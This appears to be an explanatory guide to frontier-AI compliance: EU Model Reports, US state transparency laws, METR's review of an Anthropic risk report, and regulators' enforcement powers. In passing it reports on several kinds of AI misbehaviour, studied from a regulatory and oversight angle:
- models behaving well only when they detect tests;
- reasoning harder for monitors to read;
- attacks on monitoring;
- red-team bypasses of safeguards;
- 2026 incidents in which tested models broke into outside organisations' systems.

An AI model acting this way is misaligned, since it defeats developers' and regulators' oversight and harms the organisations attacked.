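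The Code of Practice provides a standard form for the technical documentation. A signatory must publish contact details for requests and keep every version for ten years after release, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues. If the model carries systemic risk, the signatory must also have detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards ready for the AI Office.

The state transparency report can fit on one page. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's publication rules, requires any frontier developer to give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The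 statute sets no level of detail for these summaries.

New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, has almost the same list. But it lets the new state office consider further reporting requirements, so New York's list may grow. In Illinois, large developers must provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, but the Illinois General Assembly did not define that format. A sensible solution is to publish a data file alongside the system card, listing each test, the model version, the number of attempts and the result.

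### Material to write once and reuse

| Material | Technical documentation | Model Report | Transparency report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training | Full | Short version | Not required | Only what affects the risk |
| Uses and restrictions | Full | Full, with intended behaviour | Short version | Internal uses instead |
| Test results | Full, if the model carries systemic risk | Full, with samples | Summary | Results relevant to internal use |
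| Argument that the risk is acceptable | Not required | Full | Summary | Separate argument |
| Safeguards | Full, if the model carries systemic risk | Full, with their limits | Summary | Internal controls instead |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Their reports, and why the firm chose them | Extent of their involvement | Any findings on internal use |

It is easiest to write the Model Report first and cut it down for the public. The large developer's system card can then serve as the transparency report in all three states and as the public summary for the EU. Working from one text also helps prevent contradictions. The AI Office can read both versions and will notice if a risk is rated moderate in the Model Report but low in the public version.

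The conclusions are harder to reuse than the facts. A finding that the model poses no catastrophic risk under California's definition, for example, doesn't cover manipulation.

In the EU, the Code allows a Model Report to refer to documents the AI Office already has, and allows one report to cover several models if readers can't understand one model's assessment without the others'. A small or medium-sized firm can give less detail where its size and capacity require it. The small developer could therefore describe its tests more briefly, but it should still cover every part of the report.

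### The Model Report, part by part

Under the European Commission's text, the developer begins by describing the model's architecture, training and abilities in general terms, and explaining how the model differs from the developer's earlier ones. It then lists the versions it will release or use and explains how their safeguards and risks differ. It must also disclose whether it uses the model to develop, supervise or test other models.

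The developer describes how the model is intended to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The developer also provides the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. The AI Office can use this information to tell whether a harmful answer comes from a fault in the model or from a choice by its developer.

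The next part gives the reasons for proceeding. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it used, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The large developer should explain that the outside team got past its safeguards in 4 of 300 attempts in the first round, and that the developer passed the second round after adding a second filter. If it reported only the second round, the AI Office would not know how close the first version came to release.

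The evaluation results take up most of the report. The developer gives all the results relevant to understanding the risks, explains its methods, scoring and elicitation, and compares the results with human performance where possible. It also compares the risk the model poses at its full ability with the risk it poses when safeguards are in place. The report must describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had, though external evaluators can send this information to the AI Office themselves.

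For each relevant test, the developer attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops it from showing only flattering examples, but five is very few. If a model succeeds in 7% of attempts, the chance that five random transcripts include even one success is

1 − 0.93^5 ≈ 30%.

The Code therefore also requires any transcripts that materially help to explain a risk. For the large developer, those would include the 14 successful attacks on its simulated networks. The AI Office can ask for additional random samples.

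The developer then describes its safeguards, why they can withstand determined attackers, and where they fall short. For instance, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to detect later. The developer also names the attackers its security measures are meant to stop and explains any departure from the Code's standard measures. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, which is probably the part of most interest to competitors.

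Next, the developer includes reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over publishing their findings. The developer doesn't have to endorse those findings, but it does have to explain why it chose these evaluators and reviewers, or why it was entitled to go without. If the small developer publicly called for evaluators and found nobody qualified, it would document the search here.

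The developer also reports anything about the model that affects risk more broadly, such as a much more efficient training method or written reasoning that is harder for people to follow. A monitor that reads such reasoning would catch fewer problems.

### When the conclusion would fail

Alongside its reasons for proceeding, the developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. These conditions matter after release too, because the developer has to update the report if one of them comes true. "A material change in the risk" is useless as a condition, since nobody could say when it had happened. The large developer could write:

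- Somebody finds a method that gets past the filters more than once.
- New tools raise the model's success rate on the simulated networks above 10%.
- Attackers get more than five attempts, on average, before the firm closes their account.
- Somebody steals the weights.

The firm can observe each of these, so it can assign someone to watch for them.

### Submitting the report, on time or late

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It can't redact anything in the report unless national security law requires it to. If the small developer releases its model on 1 July 2027, the report is due that day.

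The firm can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, here by 22 July, if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must also send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk picture. The Code does not specify how a firm learns whether the AI Office accepts its good faith, so the firm should ask before the release.

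The extension applies only to writing the report, and the firm must still finish its full risk assessment before release. But an interim report contains the conclusion without most of the evidence, so for up to three weeks people can use a model whose test results the regulator has not seen.

### A risk argument from claim to residual risk

The justification in a Model Report is a form of safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says the justification doesn't have to be a formal proof, but its reasoning should be open enough for others to contest.

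Suppose the large developer claims that it can offer its model through a paid interface without an unacceptable risk of criminals using it to take over company networks. It can't argue that the model is incapable of this, since the model succeeded in 7% of attempts. Its argument has to rest on the safeguards. The evidence (with an invented figure for attempts per account) consists of three numbers:

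- b, the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. After no successes in 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound is 1%.
- c, the chance that the model then takes over the network. The measured rate is 7%, with an interval from 3% to 17%.
- a, the number of attempts a criminal group gets. In a trial, the firm closed accounts after five attempts on average, and it assumes that a group can open 20 accounts, which makes 100.

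If the group tries a different company each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one break-in is

R = 1 − (1 − b × c)^a.

If b is 1% and c is 7%, R is about 7%. Raising c to 17% raises R to about 16%. Without safeguards (b = 100%), a break-in would be almost certain.

The Code also requires an estimate of severity. If the firm expects 50 such groups a year, with each successful group breaking in once and causing €5 million in damage, the pessimistic estimate is about eight successful groups and €40 million in damage a year. The firm has to explain why its framework allows it to accept this much residual risk.

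The calculation has a serious weakness because it treats attempts as independent, while a group that finds a way past the filters will use it again. With b at 1%, the chance of finding at least one way through in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The firm therefore has to show that it would notice a successful bypass quickly, for example by replaying the four bypasses from the first round and checking whether its monitors catch them. It could also run more tests. With no successes in 3,000 attempts, b would be at most 0.1%, and the 63% would fall to about 10%.

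The argument covers only this route. Access for vetted security companies and theft of the weights each need a separate argument.

### Lack of ability and effective safeguards

If the model had failed in every one of many well-designed attempts, the firm could have argued that the model lacked the ability. That argument would have been simpler and would have applied to anyone who had the model, including a thief. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely largely on this kind of argument, because users can remove the safeguards.

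A firm needs different evidence to argue that its safeguards work than to argue that its model lacks an ability. A refusal by the model supports the first argument but not the second.

Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm to weaken fastest as models improve. The argument that safeguards would prevent harm lasts longer, but only if the developer keeps attacking the safeguards to check that they work. In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect the most important argument to be that a model would not try to cause harm even if it could. It is also the hardest to support, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. They therefore recommend giving evidence for all three arguments.

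### Reports on internal use

According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Models used internally may have access to training systems, security controls and weights, and staff may use versions without the usual safeguards.

The state laws don't specify what the quarterly summary on internal use must contain or how often a large developer must carry out a new assessment. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule for the summary on its own, while in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree.

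Two papers from 2026 suggest what to put in risk reports. Delaney and colleagues distinguish the threat of a model causing harm on its own initiative from the threat of an employee misusing or stealing one. They propose that the developer give evidence on means, motive and opportunity for each threat.

| | The model causes harm | An insider causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at AI research and hacking; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the internal model helps than public ones |
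| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating in training; misbehaviour in daily use | Staff vetting; record of security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, attacks on the monitoring | Number of people with access; logging; protection against manipulation by outsiders |

Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures about how a company uses its models. These include how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and what share of the computing used to run models goes to the company's internal models. A regulator could learn from these figures how much the company already depends on its models, which it can't learn from test scores.

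Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report every quarter, or within 14 days if a riskier internal model undermines the argument in the last report. If the large developer gave 200 researchers a version of its model without refusals, and its last report was based on everyone using the filtered version, it would have two weeks to explain why the risk was still acceptable. The quarterly report covers small changes that add up. The recommendations in both papers go well beyond the legal minimum.

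Some of the advice from Delaney and colleagues would improve any risk report. They tell developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain why they left out any standard type of evidence. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the developer had a good reason or didn't do the work.

One of their recommendations is to argue that internal use adds little risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. This fits less well with the Code, where that comparison isn't enough by itself. The comparison is also least useful for the models that matter most, which are more capable than anything the public can use.

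### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, because they lacked the ability to automate it. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and used AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

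METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026. The review assesses whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with its claims. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey.

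METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. A developer writing a report before release cannot have evidence from public use.

Most of the criticism concerned the survey. Most of Anthropic's older tests of autonomy had become too easy, so it relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so the survey could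 not show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant flaw in the original report. METR dropped the point from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

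METR also thought the follow-up could have pushed people towards lower answers, since Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording might also have lowered answers, because it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an option for chances below 1%.

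Two objections were more fundamental than those about the survey. The first was that Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. The second was that it had ruled out only full automation. If models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously. The second objection seems more important to me, because a developer could keep passing Anthropic's test until the danger had already arrived.

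The review also had limits. It took about two months and did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using in-house. Under the pilot's terms, Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not do so or ask for redactions. METR wants future terms to allow redactions but not a veto.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, again rated the risk from automated research as low. But the company was less confident in that rating because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to the brokerage platform Webull. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

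### Compulsory audits in Illinois

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must have an outside audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

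Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. The audit also has a narrower purpose than METR's review. An auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework without asking whether a survey of 16 employees was good enough evidence.

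### What to withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a risk report private. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on computing could reveal a new training run long before release and push competitors to speed up their own work. A detailed account of the safeguards would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues recommend describing the controls on insiders in a confidential annex, and warn that misbehaving AI systems might also read what a developer publishes.

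But outsiders can't check evidence they can't see. Readers of Anthropic's February report couldn't have known that one employee had never answered the key question, and METR found out only because Anthropic told it.

The three state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original for five years. The large developer could publish its 7% success rate and the interval around it, but remove the four methods that got past its first set of filters and explain that attackers could use them.

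These rules apply only to redactions, so a developer doesn't have to explain evidence it leaves out of the public document entirely. METR found no redactions to comment on in the section it reviewed, but the section relied heavily on non-public evidence. Since the state laws require only summaries, leaving evidence out is usually easier than redacting it.

An outside reviewer can partly make up for this by reading the full evidence and telling the public whether the missing parts matter. METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely on the developer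 alone.

In the EU, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The large developer must publish a lot for the American states anyway. The small developer has no such duty, so if it decides a summary isn't necessary, the public may learn very little about its model's risks.

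The internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in New York and Illinois. But New York's exemption refers to the act's section on frameworks, and the duty to send the summaries is in the next section, so the large developer should ask the state office to confirm that the exemption covers them.

### Late, missing and thin reports

Two cases from 2025, before these reporting duties applied, show how developers have defended late or missing reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. Outside experts called the card sparse when it appeared. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

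Neither defence would work as easily now. SB 53's exception for releases made mainly for evaluation is unlikely to cover a product offered to ordinary subscribers, and a model above the compute threshold needs a transparency report even if its developer has a better model. The Code makes no exception for experimental releases on the EU market.

In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, if a large frontier developer fails to publish a "compliant document". A short, vague report is harder to challenge than a missing one, because a few sentences may be enough to comply, provided they aren't misleading. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must publish a transparency report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

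## Answering the regulator's questions and requests for access

Once a developer has filed its documents, the authorities can ask questions about them. In the EU, the AI Office usually starts with an informal conversation. If that doesn't settle its concerns, the Commission can demand information, test the model, require changes or a withdrawal, and fine the provider. The American states have fewer options and rely mainly on lawsuits by their attorneys general.

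### Informal dialogue

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". In these meetings, the AI Office reviews a provider's risk assessment and safeguards with the provider's staff and suggests improvements. It held them throughout the year before its enforcement powers began, and expects to hold more. The AI Act doesn't require providers to take part, but the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogue isn't enough.

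The Act also allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, asking for access to a model or requiring measures. The provider can't insist on one, but it should normally accept if the AI Office offers, because it will learn what the regulator is worried about while it can still fix the problem voluntarily.

Informal answers can still cause trouble later. Suppose an engineer at the large developer says on a call that outside testers got past the safeguards "once or twice", when the Model Report records 4 successes in 300 attempts. The AI Office then has two conflicting accounts of the same tests. The firm should send a short written note after every meeting, correcting anything its staff got wrong.

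### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask for the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can also ask for information on behalf of the scientific panel, if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its work.

Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These details are the provider's main protection at this stage. For example, if the stated purpose is to check how a provider protects its model weights, but one question is about pricing, the provider can ask the Commission to explain the connection or drop the question. Article 91 sets no minimum response time. A provider that needs more time should ask early and send the finished parts by the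 original deadline.

The people who legally represent the provider, or its authorised representative in the EU, must answer the regulator's questions. Lawyers may submit the answers, but the provider remains fully responsible for any mistakes in them.

EU competition law offers some guidance on what a provider can refuse. The Court of Justice lets a company decline to answer a question that would force it to admit an infringement, but the company must still hand over existing documents. It can withhold correspondence with independent lawyers, but not with in-house ones. The courts may well apply the same rules to the AI Act, in which case a provider could have to hand over its in-house lawyers' memos.

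According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send another request if a provider doesn't reply, and can fine the provider if it doesn't answer that one either. But the Act's article on fines doesn't distinguish between first and second requests, so a provider that ignores the first one still risks a fine.

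### Evaluations with access to the model

The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information the Commission has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the scientific panel has issued a "qualified alert", its formal warning about a model. An urgent alert can therefore lead to testing without a long exchange of documents first.

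The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A draft of the detailed rules also listed the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, cover the means of access and the selection of experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

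The experts' findings will depend on which version of the model they get. They could use the large developer's paid interface to check whether the filters work, but they might see no successful attacks on company networks there. They would need the version without refusals to reproduce the 7% success rate. To find out what a thief could do with the model, they would have to retrain it, which requires either the weights or a service that lets them train it on the firm's servers.

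The provider has a legitimate interest in how access is given, because a copy of the weights outside the company increases the risk of theft. It can propose that the experts work on its servers, under accounts whose contents its own staff can't read. It can also object to an expert who isn't independent, such as one employed by a competitor. The request for access must give reasons and a deadline, and the provider can use the structured dialogue, if there is one, to agree on the technical details. Refusing access altogether can lead to a fine.

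### Required measures and withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

These powers work well on a model that stays on its developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off for EU customers within hours. They do little once a model's weights are public, because the provider can't take back the copies. The AI Office has to raise concerns about an open-weight model before release to have much effect, but it may not receive the Model Report until the day of release.

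A provider can sometimes avoid an order by offering commitments. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this to competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding of infringement. If the AI Office worried about repeated attacks through the large developer's interface, the developer could offer to close accounts after two suspicious attempts instead of five and to retest its filters every quarter. The Commission could then declare that it sees no grounds for further action and make the offer legally binding, so the developer should offer only what it can keep doing for years.

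Before the Commission imposes a measure, the provider normally has a right to be heard. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* reproduces a recital that gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Article 18 requires an authority to give exact grounds for its decision, tell the company how to appeal, and allow at least ten working days for comments. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority hears the company afterwards.

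The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. Doing so doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so a withdrawn model stays off the market during the case unless the court grants interim relief. If competitors will overtake the model within a year, the ruling on interim relief may matter more than the final judgment.

### Fines

Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is that turnover, the maximum is

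F = max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The large developer, with a turnover of €10 billion, could face a fine of up to €300 million. For the small developer, 3% of turnover is €1.2 million, so its maximum is €15 million, more than a third of its annual turnover. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion. He also notes that the 3% rate is lower than the 4% under the EU's data protection regulation and the 6% under its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

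The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently breached its duties, failed to answer a request for information, given a wrong answer, refused access to a model, or ignored a required measure. The maximum fine is the same for all of these, so a firm with a well-managed model could face the same maximum for a careless reply as another firm would for an unsafe release. However, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

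The Commission must share its preliminary findings with a provider before fining it. The provider can see the Commission's file, respond in writing, and ask the Commission to keep business secrets confidential. The implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, applies the EU's general rules for calculating deadlines, under which the day a letter arrives doesn't count and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day.

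The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals only to get its fine lowered risks having it increased.

Such cases are likely to take years. The Digital Services Act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. It didn't impose its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, until December 2025.

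### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported dozens of recipients. The Commission hasn't published their names. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, none replied immediately.

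More than 30 developers had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Many of these requests could have been avoided by publishing the summary or answering the questions.

The AI Office also questioned some developers of the most advanced models about:

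- how they protect the model, both physically and against hacking, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside recommendations on safety
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Good informal contact can apparently spare a company formal questions. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that haven't signed the Code can expect additional requests.

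*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that in October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

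The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Proceedings would give the companies their first chance to test the Act's procedural safeguards, and opening them would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement.

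### Preparing to answer

Before a request arrives, a provider should decide who will answer it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini recommends clear responsibility inside the company, a way to escalate difficult questions, legal review and a check for accuracy. In practice, the provider needs one named contact and a deputy who reads requests when the contact is away. A provider outside the EU should also make sure its authorised representative forwards letters the same day.

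The firm should keep dated versions of every document, including those it has replaced, so that the contact can retrieve the framework, Model Report, test logs and security plan as they stood on any given day. Suppose the AI Office asks the large developer in October 2027 how it protected its weights the previous June, and the firm has moved to a new data centre in between. The contact would need the security plan that applied in June, because the current one describes the new data centre.

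If the regulator asks for a document that never existed, the firm should say so. It can write one now, with the current date, and explain how it handled the matter at the time. Submitting a new policy that looks old is far more dangerous than admitting that none existed, because it can mislead the regulator. The firm should also stop any automatic deletion of relevant emails and logs as soon as a request arrives.

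Answers must also agree with what the company has told the public. Suppose the large developer claims on its website that outside experts had "full access" to its model, but according to its records they never had the version without refusals. An accurate answer to the AI Office would contradict the website, so the developer should correct the website and tell the AI Office that it has done so. In California, the claim could also breach SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements if it concerned catastrophic risk.

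For each factual claim in a reply, the firm can record the source document, its version, and who confirmed the claim. Someone who didn't draft the reply should check it against those sources. These steps help the firm show that any remaining mistake wasn't negligent. If the firm finds a mistake after sending the reply, it should correct it at once.

The small developer can manage with its legal director as the contact and one engineer as deputy. It might rehearse once by giving itself a week to answer the questions the AI Office asked in August 2026. At the large developer, the security, research and policy teams may each send the regulator their own version of events, so all replies should go through one person.

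### The AI Office's staff and sources

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the AI Office who works on AI safety. If 15 providers fall under the rules for systemic risk, the upper end of what the Code's drafters expected, the unit would have 2.4 people per provider. They would have to read every Model Report, check the answers to requests, follow up incidents and talk to the company, which may replace its models several times a year.

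Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources weren't growing in line with its tasks. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the present number, but providers' models will also have changed a lot by then.

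The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

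*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three further channels through which the regulator receives information. Anyone can report a suspected infringement. Companies that build products on a model can complain that its provider has breached its duties, for example by withholding documentation they need. People who work with a provider can report problems confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

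The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of the three for safety, because most outsiders can't see how a company tests its models. It also gives providers another reason to answer accurately, because an employee who knows that a reply is wrong can now tell the AI Office directly.

### Getting access to models

The AI Office and its external evaluators struggled in 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. That may have helped the Commission understand the model's hacking abilities, but the AI Office needs its own access to check a provider's risk assessment.

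Virkkunen pointed out at the time that requests for access would become mandatory in August, Agence Europe reported. The Commission has also promised a blueprint for structured access, meaning agreed arrangements for who may use a model, in what version and under what security. It would save weeks of negotiation over each model.

Article 92 gives the AI Office a clear basis for testing a model on the EU market, but a provider could contest a request for a model it uses only in-house or offers only to selected American customers. The US government may also object. It has used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take models offline, and for a time it wanted its own review before Britain's AI Security Institute tested new models. A provider could face an EU fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it, and Article 92 makes no exception for that situation. The provider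 would do best to tell both governments about the conflict early and propose testing on servers in the United States.

### The dispute over models in testing

Critics doubt that the AI Act covers the summer 2026 incidents, because the models broke out during tests and the Act exempts research and testing before a model is on the market. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend to such cases. Lawyers raised the research exemption again in October.

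Virkkunen says existing legislation can deal with rogue AI systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. The Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg.

The Commission's position is strongest when the model was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only the time before a model goes on sale. A provider can't use it to excuse a dangerous test of a released model. One of the two models in OpenAI's break-in was Sol, the company's flagship. The other was an internal research model, and the exemption may well protect the company for that one.

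The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. The Commission could argue that a model attacking real companies was being tested in such conditions, but an accidental escape hardly fits the definition. The Commission would have a stronger case arguing that the provider's risk assessment for its released models was inadequate, using the incident as evidence.

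Critics also say the AI Office is too cautious. In July, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of experts urged it to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. Christoph worries that dialogues could end in vague assurances, and that providers would then conclude the office wants to avoid confrontation. The requests of 24 August show that it was willing to act quickly. But asking questions takes less effort than using its other formal powers, and a small unit that opens two large investigations at once will have little time for anyone else.

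### Who enforces the state laws

In California, developers file with the Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for breaching its duties on frameworks, reports and incidents. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue the company themselves if it retaliates against them for raising safety concerns.

New York separates the roles in the same way. The Department of Financial Services receives the filings, and the state's attorney general can sue, with a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. In Illinois, the Attorney General enforces the law and also receives the incident reports and, from 2028, the audits, which should make violations easier to spot than in the other two states.

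None of the three laws gives an agency anything like the AI Office's power to test a model or have it withdrawn. An attorney general can use general powers to subpoena documents, but would normally need to suspect a violation first. The penalties are also much smaller. A $1 million penalty is about 0.01% of the large developer's annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the firm would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and the documents that might come out in it.

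### Federal bills and state law

Congress is considering several proposals that would change who supervises developers in the United States. The most detailed is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for comment in June 2026 before introducing a bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

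The federal draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks much like California's, and it adopts California's figures for catastrophic risk. The main change is the penalty of up to $1 million a day. A large developer that published a required document 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the draft, compared with up to $1 million in California if a court counted the delay as one violation.

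For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. State laws on the use or deployment of models would stay in force. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards, but the text doesn't distinguish federalizing a law from overriding it. The line between development and deployment is also unclear. SB 53's framework covers development, but its transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so a court might have to decide whether California could still require that report.

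Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. His objection has some merit, since Congress has been slow to pass AI laws and the states could not fill new gaps during those three years. In the draft's favor, one set of rules is easier to follow than three, and its daily penalties are much harsher than the states'.

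Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off any model that cost at least $100 million to train. The details of this duty would matter most to developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't do this, while those that host their own models probably already can.

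The Senate draft goes furthest. It would let the government block unsafe models before release, a power that even the AI Office lacks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading the negotiations, according to Stan. In mid-September, the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and hadn't published a text. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

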